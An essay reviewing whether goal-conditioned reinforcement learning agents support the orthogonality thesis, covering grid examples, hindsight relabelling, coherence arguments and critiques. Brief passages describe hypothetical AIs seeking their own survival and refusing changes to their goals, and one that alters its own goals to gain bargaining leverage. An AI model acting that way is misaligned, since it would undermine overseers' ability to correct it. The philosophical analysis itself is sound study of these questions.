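# Whether goals of reaching target states can support the orthogonality thesis

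## Goal-conditioned agents and the orthogonality thesis

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and its goals are independent of each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. By intelligence, Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and maximizing the number of paperclips.

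The thesis matters to arguments about risk from advanced AI because, if it is true, designers cannot count on an intelligent system to have good values. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, conclude that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". Bostrom paired the thesis with the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same intermediate things, such as their own survival. Together, the two claims suggest that a highly capable system could be dangerous if its final goal has nothing to do with human welfare.

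Bostrom attached some limits. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated motivations, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His claim also concerns what is logically possible. He did not say that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent agent a goal of their choosing. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a similarly modest lesson, that training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular final goal. (Writers on the subject also distinguish a weak form of the thesis from a strong one, as Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* does.)

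Philosophers and AI researchers still dispute the thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values because evolved intelligence is value-laden. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This argument covers only evolved organisms and leaves open what trained software can be like. Defenders of the thesis often argue that certain agents can exist. *General purpose intelligence*, which defends a slightly narrower version, begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. A working example, even one far below superintelligence, would help such a case. Goal-conditioned agents, which are programs that take a goal as an input and pursue it with a single learned policy, seem to be one.

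### Reinforcement learning on a small grid

Most goal-conditioned agents come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. As an example, a robot stands on a four-by-four grid of floor tiles. Tile (1,1) is in the south-west corner, and tile (4,2) is in the fourth column from the west and the second row from the south.

The *state* describes the situation at a given moment, which here is the tile the robot stands on. An *action* is a move available to the robot, which here is one tile north, south, east or west. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "go east as far as the wall, then north". A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in a run.

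The *reward* is a number that the robot receives after each action. Suppose the designer wants the robot at (4,4), and so sets a reward of −1 for every move that ends on any other tile and 0 for a move that ends there, at which point the run stops. From (1,1) the shortest route takes six moves and earns −5 in total. A route that wanders for ten moves earns −9. Learning consists in adjusting the policy so that the expected total goes up. (Researchers usually apply a discount, so that later rewards count for less.)

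Many algorithms use a *value function*, an estimate of the total reward still to come from a given state. With the best possible play, a tile next to the target has value 0 and the starting tile has value −5. An agent with accurate values for every tile only has to step towards higher values.

### One policy for many goals

A policy learned in this way works for only one destination. If the designer wants the robot at (1,4) instead, training has to start again. A *goal-conditioned policy* avoids this by taking the goal as a second input. In their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define it as a function that takes the state and an encoding of the goal and returns an action. On tile (2,2), a good policy returns "north" or "east" if the goal is (4,4), and "south" or "west" if the goal is (1,1).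 The *goal space* is the set of all goals that a user can give the agent. If every tile can be a goal, the goal space here has sixteen members, and the policy has to handle 256 pairs of state and goal. Colas and colleagues trace the idea of one agent with many goals to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. They also note that a set of separate policies, one for each goal, fits the same definition, since the goal input can simply select which policy to use.

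A universal value function approximator uses one function for many goals instead of a separate function for each. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a function $V(s,g)$ to estimate the future reward from state $s$ when the goal is $g$. In their main design, one network turns the state into a short list of numbers, a second does the same for the goal, and a simple operation combines the two lists into a value. Neighbouring states tend to have similar values, and so do neighbouring goals, so the function can estimate values for pairs of states and goals that were not in its training data. In a maze of four rooms, the researchers trained on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. The resulting policy scored 24 per cent, where random moves score 0 and optimal play scores 100. In the video game Ms Pacman, where each goal was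 to eat the pellet at a given point on the screen, a function trained on 29 pellets approximated the values well for five pellets outside the training set. The paper's definition of a goal allows sets of states and even arbitrary reward functions, but its experiments mostly use the simple case in which a goal is a state and entering that state earns the reward.

Rewards as bare as those on the grid make learning slow, because an untrained agent seldom arrives anywhere it was sent. Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, gets useful lessons out of the failures. The method starts from a formal definition of a goal as a yes/no test on states:

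$$f_g : S \to \{0,1\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, and the agent achieves goal $g$ by reaching any state $s$ with $f_g(s)=1$. The goal can be to reach one exact state, such as tile (4,4), or any state with a given property, such as being in the fourth column.

Suppose the goal is (4,4) and the robot has six moves. It goes east, north, north, east, south and east, which takes it through (2,1), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,2) to (4,2). Every move earns −1, so the rewards don't distinguish useful moves from useless ones. Relabelling keeps the record of the run but replaces the goal (4,4) with (4,2), the tile where the robot ended up. The test for the new goal returns 1 on that tile, the last reward changes from −1 to 0, and the failed run becomes a successful run to (4,2), though four moves would have been enough. The learner can also relabel the first four moves with the tile they reached,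 (3,3), and those moves form a shortest route. In the experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, the best results came from relabelling each step with states that the agent reached later in the same run.

Rewriting the record is legitimate because the goal affects which moves the robot chooses but not where a move leads. A step east from (2,3) ends on (3,3) whatever the robot was trying to do. The method needs a learning algorithm that can use data gathered under one policy to improve another, and a way to find, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. The second requirement is easy to meet when the goals are themselves states, since every state satisfies the goal of being in it.

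In one test, the agent had to turn a string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit per move. A standard algorithm solved this for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues then gave a simulated robot arm three tasks: pushing a box to a target position, sliding a puck to a target position, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The underlying algorithm solved none of them without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noise added to its observations. The agent also learned faster when it trained on many different goals, even if only one of them was of interest.

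Recent work takes this further. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that learn about every goal at once from each step of experience. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) describes an agent that receives no outside reward. It selects its own goals, values none of them above the others, and still learns to solve tasks in training times comparable to those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

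### From swappable goals to orthogonality

Agents of this kind suggest an argument for the orthogonality thesis.

1. The same network, with the same weights, serves many goals.
2. Changing the goal leaves the competence in place. A robot that receives (1,4) in place of (4,4) has lost nothing of what it learned about where its moves lead.
3. So the competence does not fix the goal.

The argument is a serious objection to the view that skill at reaching goals must come with particular goals. A trained goal-conditioned agent has its skill stored in its weights and receives its goal as an input, which a user can change between runs. The faster learning with many goals is evidence that the skill is partly shared across goals, and that the network is more than a set of separate policies.

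The second step is still less secure than it looks. Competence declined when Schaul and colleagues moved the goals to an unfamiliar room. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a failed attempt to find a goal-directed reasoning ability inside a small trained agent and point it at other goals. The experimenter instead found reflexes tied to particular goals, and could only partly redirect them. An agent built from such reflexes may behave well on every goal in its training set without having one general competence that stays fixed while the goals vary.

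Everitt and colleagues cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's informal definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agents described above pursue many goals in one environment, so they illustrate the thesis only at a low level of intelligence. At higher levels, the thesis has to be supported by argument.

This objection concerns the goal axis. The goals that researchers swap are nearly all places to reach, such as a tile, a pellet, or a position for a box. The thesis covers more or less any final goal, and Bostrom's own examples are mostly of another kind. One is to calculate the decimal places of pi indefinitely, which has no last digit to reach. A paperclip maximizer has no end point either, because its goal is the largest possible total over the whole future. If a robot can reach any of sixteen tiles with equal skill, its competence is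 independent of its destination, but that competence may still depend on whether the goal is about how the journey goes, how long a condition lasts, or what somebody else believes.

Some goals that do not look like target states may be expressible as target states if the designer describes the state differently, which would narrow this gap. For the other goals, the evidence would have to come from agents trained on them directly.

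### Goals that are not simply destinations

A household robot can supply an example of each kind of goal at issue.

- A *temporally extended goal* concerns the order or timing of events. The robot is to vacuum the kitchen floor before it mops it. A wet, clean floor looks the same whichever job came first, so a test on the final state cannot tell success from failure unless the state includes some record of the past.

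- A *maintenance goal* is to keep a condition true over time, for example to keep the living room between 19 and 21 degrees all winter. The border with target states can be thin. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that engineers commonly write goals as states in setpoint tracking, where a controller has to bring a quantity such as a temperature to a chosen value and hold it there. If a run continues after arrival, a penalty for every step off the target rewards staying as well as getting there.

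- An *avoidance goal* is never to let a condition become true: the robot must never let the bath overflow. On the grid, the run that ended on (4,2) passed through (2,2) on the way. Someone who wanted the robot at (4,2) would count it as a success, and someone who wanted the robot never to touch (2,2) would count it as a failure.

- A *socially defined goal* depends for its success on the beliefs, choices or agreements of other agents. The robot is to get two flatmates to agree on a cleaning rota. A sheet of paper on the fridge is not enough, because the flatmates have to accept what is on it.

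- An *observation-based goal* defines success by what the agent's sensors report. The robot is to tidy the bedroom until its camera image matches a photograph of the room when tidy. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, trained a robot in this manner to push a rope into a given shape, with a reward only when the robot's observation exactly matched a goal observation. The contrast is with an *environment goal*, whose success depends on how the world is, whether or not the agent can sense it. Clothes pushed under the bed, out of the camera's view, would satisfy the photograph and leave the bedroom untidy.

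## What the orthogonality thesis requires of an agent's range of goals

Whether a robot that can reach any tile on a grid supports the orthogonality thesis depends on how much the thesis claims. Writers use the name for at least three claims, which get stronger down the list:

- *No forced goal.* Intelligence does not compel an agent to have one particular final goal.
- *Wide range.* More or less any final goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence. This is the claim that Bostrom made.
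- *No extra cost.* An agent with a given final goal need not be more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires.

A few dissimilar goals are enough to show that intelligence doesn't force an agent to have any particular goal. The opposing view is a universal claim, for example that every capable AI will end up caring only about its own survival, so a single capable agent that cares about something else refutes it. Similarly, two equally skilled robots, one heading for (4,4) and the other for (1,1), refute the claim that skill on the grid leads to the goal of reaching (4,4). The goals should be far apart, because most of what a robot does to reach (4,4) would also help it reach a neighboring tile. An opponent could still argue that intelligence forces a *kind* of goal, and that capable agents always want to bring about some state. Robots aiming for each of the sixteen tiles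 would be no evidence against that view, because every one of them wants to bring about a state.

The wide-range claim needs a goal space that covers many kinds of goal, and a large number of goals does not help if they are all alike. A robot that can aim for any tile on a thousand-by-thousand grid has a million goals, but they are all goals of reaching a tile. Adding a single goal about order, such as visiting (1,4) before (4,4), would provide more evidence than enlarging the grid from 16 tiles to a million. Bostrom's "more or less" leaves room for exceptions, so the coverage need not be complete. But if agents could pursue no goals about the order of events, the gap would be too big to count as an exception.

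To test the no-extra-cost claim, a researcher has to compare performance across goals, and raw scores mislead because some goals are harder than others. Suppose that $V_A(g)$ is the agent's score on goal $g$, and $V^*(g)$ is the best score that any policy could get. The useful figure is the gap between them:

$$V^*(g) - V_A(g)$$

On the grid, the best possible score from (1,1) to (4,4) is −5. A robot that takes eight moves scores −7, which is 2 below the best. The best score from (1,1) to the neighboring tile (2,1) is 0, and if the same robot takes five moves to get there, it scores −4, which is 4 below the best. The robot's raw score is higher for the nearby tile, but it is worse at pursuing that goal because it falls further short of the best score. A full comparison would also count the training and computation used for each goal, since a goal can take a lot of both to learn even if the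 finished agent pursues it perfectly.

### Two pairs of weak and strong forms

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an Arbital article, explains a weak and a strong form of the thesis with an imaginary offer. Aliens promise a million dollars for every paperclip that people make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so the goal is tractable. According to the weak form, some possible agent therefore pursues this goal without payment. The strong form adds that this agent can be at least as good at making paperclips as an equally capable agent that does it for the money. Yudkowsky's weak form is the wide-range claim, limited to tractable goals, and his strong form is the no-extra-cost claim.

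Yudkowsky excludes contradictory goals from the orthogonality thesis, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. He also excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some reason other than valuing paperclips. Vacuuming before mopping and keeping a room warm all winter are goals about what happens in the world, so his version of the thesis should cover them.

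The strong form of the orthogonality thesis could be false. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if it had a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and perhaps the same blind spot would make it a poor planner. An agent that made paperclips for pay would not have this problem. Researchers would find it hard to compare the two using trained agents. Such agents are usually given goals through reward, so there is no clear line between a robot that wants paperclips and one that makes them for the reward.

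*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses "weak" and "strong" in another sense, based on the agent's environment. The strong form claims that more or less any pair of intelligence level and final goal is compatible in *every* environment, while the weak form claims only that for more or less any such pair there is *some* environment in which the two are compatible.

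Their counterexamples concern agents that have to deal with other powerful agents. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward if she cooperates. Alice doesn't believe the promise, because she can foresee that the AI will gain nothing by rewarding her once she has cooperated. If the AI can visibly change its own goals so that breaking its promise would work against them, Alice will cooperate and the AI will do better, even by the standard of its old goals. A more intelligent AI would see more such opportunities, so its goals would depend on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues say that cases like this count against only their strong form of the thesis. They accept the full thesis for an AI so dominant that it can ignore how others treat it.

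Yudkowsky distinguishes the weak and strong theses by how much difficulty a goal adds to building an agent, while Miller and colleagues distinguish them by the environments in which an agent can keep its goal. The grid robot and the simulated arm of Andrychowicz and colleagues had no other agents to bargain with, so their success isn't evidence about whether an agent would keep its goal under competition. From here on, "weak" and "strong" have Yudkowsky's meanings.

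### What one architecture can prove

Leaving out the "more or less", the wide-range claim has this logical form:

$$\forall g\ \ \forall i\ \ \exists A:\quad \text{Goal}(A)=g\ \ \text{and}\ \ \text{Intelligence}(A)=i$$

The orthogonality thesis requires that, for every goal and every level of intelligence, some possible agent has both. The agent can differ for each pair of goal and intelligence level. A design that cannot pursue a certain goal therefore does not refute the thesis, because another design might be able to. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose design lets it care only about its own sense data.

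Similarly, a successful design proves only that agents can exist for the goals it can be given. The grid robot shows that modestly competent agents can exist for sixteen goals. Its goal input cannot encode "visit (1,4) before (4,4)", so its success is not evidence for or against the possibility of an agent with that goal. If researchers tried many designs on one kind of goal and all failed, that would be some evidence against the thesis, though far from a refutation.

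Defenders of the thesis also make arguments that don't rely on trained agents. One is that the space of possible minds is enormous. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ candidates, and it would be surprising if none of them wanted paperclips. Yudkowsky admits that this argument works equally well for any property of a mind, which makes it a weak guide to goals in particular. He gives more weight to mathematical descriptions of ideal agents whose goals can be chosen freely. Those agents need impractical amounts of computing power, and the simplest of them have to be larger than their environments. Trained agents need realistic amounts of computing power but allow only a narrow choice of goals.

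The orthogonality thesis concerns *orthogonality in design*, which means that engineers could build an agent for any goal, with a separate agent for each goal if necessary. This is easy to confuse with *orthogonality at runtime*, which means that one finished agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. A goal-conditioned agent shows orthogonality at runtime within its own goal space.

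If orthogonality holds at runtime, it also holds in design. An engineer can start with a robot that accepts any tile as its goal and build sixteen robots from that design, each with its goal permanently set to a different tile. But sixteen robots that can each reach only one tile would show orthogonality in design for sixteen goals without showing it at runtime, because none of them could change destination.

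An agent would be fully flexible at runtime if it had three separate parts: a model of the world, a planner that works out the consequences of actions, and a reward function that ranks those consequences. Swapping the reward function would then change only the agent's goal. But planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation, so engineers usually train a policy that maps situations straight to actions. Such a policy may keep only the information that mattered for the reward in training, and it can be useless for a different reward. When such an agent fails on a new kind of goal, the failure is evidence against orthogonality at runtime, but only weak evidence about orthogonality in design, since another agent with the same amount of training might have learned the new goal from the start.

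### Goals that any behaviour would satisfy

Letting more things count as goals would address the problem that the grid robot's goals are too much alike, but taken far enough, it makes the thesis trivial. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the reason in a debate about whether intelligent agents must have goals. The debate partly concerned utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent prefers it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sums up Shah's argument in two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

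To see why the first premise is true, take any policy $\pi$, however silly, and let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ the next action. Then define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets 1 at every step. Suppose the grid robot alternates between (1,1) and (2,1) for six moves. It scores 6 under the $U$ written for that policy, and any six moves that depart from the pattern score at most 5, so alternating is optimal. The same method works for a robot whose motors follow a random number generator, once someone has recorded its sequence of movements.

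If every such $U$ counted as a goal, the thesis would be trivially true of these goals, because the policy used to define each $U$ pursues it perfectly. Intelligence would make no difference either. An engineer could connect an excellent predictor of the future to a motor that ignores its predictions, and the resulting machine would combine great intelligence with whatever "goal" fitted the motor's movements. Nobody who disputes the orthogonality thesis denies that such a machine could exist.

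One way to avoid this problem is to count only preferences over states as goals, regardless of how a state came about. Richard Ngo examined this option in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and concluded that Shah is broadly right. In his example, a traveller goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. Spending $150 to end up in the same place looks irrational if only states matter, but a traveller who has preferences over whole trajectories may simply like round trips.

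But limiting goals to states excludes too much. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants to write a book so timeless that at least one person reads it every year for a thousand years. The world need not contain evidence of success at any single moment, because records of earlier readers can disappear or be false. He credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo also observes that people who care about keeping rules or acting virtuously seem to care about how things happen as well as how they end. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

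### A standard between states and histories

A usable standard would count the author's book as a goal and exclude a goal that somebody infers from a robot's twitches. One candidate, from *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, is to assign value only to the final state of a run and none to the steps before it. Some policies are then optimal only if the agent is completely indifferent between final states.

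Suppose the grid robot may also stand still, and that a run lasts six steps, long enough to get from any tile to any other. If the robot starts on (1,1), always standing still is optimal only if ending on (1,1) is at least as good as ending on any other tile. The same reasoning applies to each of the sixteen starting tiles, so for this policy to be optimal from all of them, every tile must have the same value. A robot that always stands still is therefore not pursuing any preference among final tiles. If the designer can also attach rewards to earlier steps without restriction, every policy is again optimal for some choice of rewards.

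The theorem gives a clear sense in which behaviour can fail to fit any goal. It applies when an agent makes choices now to influence something later, which is also what people usually have in mind when they worry about a system with long-term plans. But the proof fails unless the agent knows exactly which state it is in. A standard based on final states would also exclude the book and the song, unless the state included a reliable record of the past. One reader objected that anyone can redescribe a system's distant effects so that it appears to aim at them. The post's author replied that the theorem needs only a notion of distance in space and time, but this did not settle the matter.

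Simplicity is another possible test of whether a system has a goal. The commenter on Shah's argument accepts his logic and proposes asking whether the shortest program that reproduces a system's behaviour contains a goal and a procedure for pursuing it. For a robot that twitches at random, the shortest program would just list the twitches, and adding a goal would make it longer. The test's weakness is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and therefore on which concepts are basic in that language.

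Histories can also be grouped together when nobody is likely to care about the difference between them. Two random sequences of twitches would be in the same group, so no goal could favour one over the other, while a history with vacuuming first and a history with mopping first would be in different groups. This gives sensible results, but only because it relies on people's judgement of which differences matter. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, looks at the agent itself instead. Being able to describe a creature's twitching as maximizing something does not show that the creature has that preference.

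None of these proposals defines a goal in a way that everyone would accept, but a more modest standard is enough for judging goal-conditioned agents. Someone should be able to state the goal before the run without mentioning what the agent's policy will do, and many different histories should satisfy it and many should fail it. The function $U$ fails this standard because nobody can write it down without consulting the policy, and because only one way of behaving gets the top score. Vacuuming before mopping and the thousand-year book both pass. In the vacuuming case, a robot can do both jobs by any route and in any style as long as the order is right.

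Goal-conditioned agents suit this standard well because they receive the goal as an input before they act on it. Hindsight relabelling is useful for training, but a relabelled run is no evidence that the robot was pursuing the new goal, for the same reason that $U$ is no evidence. A fair test counts only the goals that the robot received in advance.

### The objection that the agent has only one aim

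A critic can accept all this and still deny that a goal-conditioned agent has many final goals. On this view, the robot has a single standing aim: to reach whatever tile it receives. Each tile is information the robot uses to pursue that aim, just as a taxi driver uses each passenger's address without acquiring a new final goal.

The mathematics of these agents fits this description. Treat the tile and the goal together as one enlarged state $(s,g)$, and let $f_g(s)$ be the test from hindsight relabelling that returns 1 if the state satisfies the goal. A single reward rule then covers every case:

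$$R(s,g)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f_g(s)=1\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The 256 pairs of tile and goal become 256 states of one problem, and the robot has one policy and one fixed reward rule. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a related claim about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It calls them "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from their users and they have no drive of their own.

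One reply is to fix the input. If an engineer permanently wires the goal to (4,4), the robot heads for (4,4) from every tile and never does anything else. Its standing aim no longer affects what it does. The thesis only requires that such an agent be possible, and the robot's ability to navigate did not depend on anyone being able to change its goal.

This answers the objection as far as behaviour goes. But an agent that pursues a goal for its own sake could show this by how it acts when the goal is threatened. On the usual reasoning, which Miller and colleagues describe, an AI that wants paperclips will judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, and so will normally refuse. An agent whose only aim was to satisfy its current instruction might welcome a change, and might even swap a hard instruction for an easy one. The grid robot has no action that affects its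 own goal input, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which kind of agent it is. Experiments like those of Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore show that one set of skills can serve many goals, but not that an agent could be attached to each of those goals and protect it.

### The objection that values and intelligence develop together

Another criticism denies that skill and goals are so cleanly separable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, makes a general argument about computation that applies beyond evolved organisms. An agent that tried to work out every consequence of every option would never finish. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess allows around $4\times10^{88}$ sequences, and real situations are even more open-ended. Heylighen argues that an intelligent agent must therefore ignore almost everything, and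 that it uses its values to determine what is relevant. An agent with one rigid goal and no other values would have nothing to guide its attention.

Heylighen thinks language models avoid the difficulty because they learn human values along with human knowledge. On his account, a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible will continue in ways people would find plausible and won't propose human bodies as raw material. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models. He also draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for whom achieving a goal meant keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits rather than reaching a single target state. If Ashby was right about goals in general, agents that pursue target states are not representative of goal-directed agents.

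The argument from relevance is the more general of the two, but it does not show that an agent needs human values, or even varied values, to judge what is relevant. Heylighen says that a searcher can avoid the explosion of possibilities if it can estimate at each step whether it is moving in the right direction. A learned value function makes this estimate, and the one that Schaul and colleagues trained made it for many different goals. Chess programs play far better than people while aiming only to win. Mazes and chessboards are closed worlds, though, and Heylighen's argument is about open ones. The argument about language models concerns one way of building an AI. It may be right about that without refuting the thesis, which only requires that some other design be possible.

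*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* requires more than possibility. For a given goal, the question is whether developers could realistically create a general intelligence that has it. The evidence the post cites suggests they could not, since systems with narrow training objectives have so far acquired narrow abilities. For example, protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines only play chess. The post calls each of these failures to generalize weak evidence, and its other example, that language models are bad at understanding images, is out of date.

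The evidence also does not separate the effects of a narrow goal from those of narrow training. A chess engine has no information about the wider world because it was trained only on chess, and training it on several different goals on the same board might not have changed that. Goal-conditioned training suggests a way to separate the two. Developers can train an agent on many goals to give it broad skill, then fix its goal input to one narrow goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that training on many goals sped up learning. If that pattern holds at larger scale, a very capable agent with a narrow goal may be possible, but it may have to start out with many goals. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds for general intelligence.

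Some links between goals and intelligence are hard to deny. A worm with 302 neurons has no concept of a job, so it cannot want one. Bostrom's exception for very unintelligent systems covers the worm, but capable agents have limits too. Any agent smaller than its world has to simplify the world to think about it, and may be unable to represent some goals in those simplified terms. Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" builds on links of this kind. She holds that intelligence does not determine an agent's goals, but also that an agent's mind does not divide cleanly into beliefs and values. As an agent learns better ways to describe the world, it may have to reinterpret what it wanted.

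Obliqueness is compatible with the claim that intelligence forces no particular goal. But it casts some doubt on the no-extra-difficulty claim, since some goals may be harder than others for an intelligent agent to keep stable as it learns. "Be on tile (4,4)" is an easy goal to keep stable because nothing the robot could learn would change what the words mean. It is harder with "Get the flatmates to agree", because an agent that learns more about people may revise its idea of agreement. Good results with tiles may therefore be weak evidence about goals whose terms can be reinterpreted.

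### How much of the thesis arguments about risk need

Arguments about the dangers of advanced AI need only part of the wide-range claim. Arbital names two statements that rely on the thesis. The first is that people could build an AI with good goals. The second is that they could fail, and that the AI would not then become good on its own. The second statement requires only that a highly intelligent agent can have some goals that are harmful or indifferent to human welfare. It would still be true if half of all conceivable goals were impossible for an intelligent agent.

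A target-state goal can easily be indifferent in this sense. The instruction to reach (4,4) contains nothing about what the robot may knock over on the way. For the risk argument, the grid robot's narrow range of goals matters less than its low competence. The argument also needs a premise about which goals developers are likely to produce, and the orthogonality thesis does not supply one.

Yudkowsky reports, warning that he may not be quoting exactly, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some significant probability to a world in which only certain goals stay stable in powerful AI systems that reflect on themselves. Goals friendly to humans might not be among them. In that case, the strong form of the thesis would be false, and a safe system would be harder to build than if it were true.

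## Surveys of the goals researchers give agents and people set themselves

The doubt about goal-conditioned agents depends on the assumption that researchers nearly always ask them to reach a state. The survey by Colas and colleagues allows a rough check of this. It mainly covers *autotelic* agents, which choose their own goals during training, and its table classifies 27 systems by the type of goal they pursue.

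| Type of goal | Example | Basis of the reward | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target features of a state | Put a block at given coordinates, or make the camera view match an image | Distance from the target | 20 |
| Yes/no problem | "Grow any blue object" | Satisfied or not | 3 |
| Balance of objectives | Weigh the environment's reward against a bonus for exploring | Weighted sum | 2 |
| Choice from a list | Perform skill number 7 | A separate reward for each item | 2 |

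For a goal of the first type, a function $\varphi$ picks out the features of the state that matter. In the simplest version, the agent succeeds when those features are within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the target $z_g$:

$$R_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D(\varphi(s),z_g)<\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On the grid, $\varphi$ could keep only the column number. In 11 of the 20 systems the target is an image, so the goals in those systems are also observation-based.

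Some of the other seven systems have goals closer to target states than their labels suggest. For example, DIAYN learns a set of numbered skills by rewarding the agent for entering states from which its current skill can be identified, so each skill amounts to reaching recognizable states. Never Give Up and Agent57, the two systems that balance objectives, have a different kind of goal. Their goal is a set of weights on several rewards, and the agent tries to maximize the weighted total, so, like a paperclip maximizer, it has no state at which it is finished.

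The table understates the role of language because it leaves out agents that receive their goals from outside, as most of the language-instructed agents in the survey do. Colas and colleagues quote an instruction from a training environment called BabyAI to open a yellow door after opening a purple one. This is a temporally extended goal, yet they also write that every approach they review uses goals whose completion can be judged from a single state. The door instruction looks like an exception, unless the state includes a record of which door the agent opened first.

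Colas and colleagues trace the pattern to the standard framework of reinforcement learning, which uses a *Markov reward function*. This is a rule that scores each step from the current state, the action and the next state, with no memory of earlier steps. Such a rule cannot take into account whether the agent has jumped twice, or whether a ball was to the left of the sofa yesterday. A designer can get round this by adding a feature to the state, such as how it differs from the initial state. The reward function could also have a memory, but few researchers had tried that. Colas and colleagues would also like agents to pursue goals about their own knowledge, and goals that combine a maximum with a limit, such as walking as fast as possible while keeping power consumption below a threshold. Keeping power consumption below the threshold is a maintenance goal.

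### What it means for a state to be the goal

Even target-state goals vary in what counts as success, and papers often leave this unclear. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review methods for working out which of an agent's past actions led to an outcome. They define a goal as an order of preference among possible histories, which may leave some histories unranked. Few of the methods they review define goals that carefully. Most represent the goal by an object, such as a state, an observation, a sentence, an amount of reward to collect, or an amount to collect within a time limit. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that if the object is a state, the goal could be to visit it in the middle of the run or to be in it at the end.

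The earlier six-move run on the grid, which passed through (2,2) on the way to (4,2), shows the difference. Suppose the robot's goal $g$ had been (2,2), and write $s_t$ for the tile it stands on after move $t$. There are at least three ways to judge the run:

- *Visit:* $s_t=g$ for some $t$. The robot succeeded on its second move.
- *End:* $s_6=g$. The robot failed, because it ended on (4,2).
- *Stay:* $s_t=g$ for as many values of $t$ as possible. The robot managed one, and a robot that could stand still would have managed five.

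All three readings are nearly equivalent if a run stops as soon as the robot arrives, as in the original grid task. They differ if the run continues, and "stay" is then a maintenance goal. A survey that sorts papers by how they represent goals would put all three under target states. The 20 systems in the table may therefore pursue slightly more varied goals than that label implies, though none of these readings covers a goal about the order of two events.

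### Signs of change since 2020

Colas and colleagues first published their survey in 2020, before most of the agents built on large language models, which take goals as ordinary sentences. The usual definition of a goal within goal-conditioned reinforcement learning has changed little since. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) define goals as desired states or observations, or anything one can compare with them, and say most of the literature does the same. Their method imitates relabelled runs but also treats a run's distance from its original goal as a sign that the actions were poor. They do not assume that an agent can receive a goal written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Someone must first translate such a goal into observable states, waypoints, or trajectory properties that a rule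 can check.

That last option allows for some goals about trajectories, such as "vacuum before mopping", which a simple rule can check. Zhang and colleagues also list mission rules that depend on history among their test conditions. But their main definition is still about outcomes that resemble states.

*Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the field as learning a single policy for "reaching diverse target states". Some of the recent methods it lists encode the target using the number of steps between states, while others use the states an agent is likely to occupy in future or the parts of the world it can control. These methods could all make agents better at reaching target states without adding any other kind of goal.

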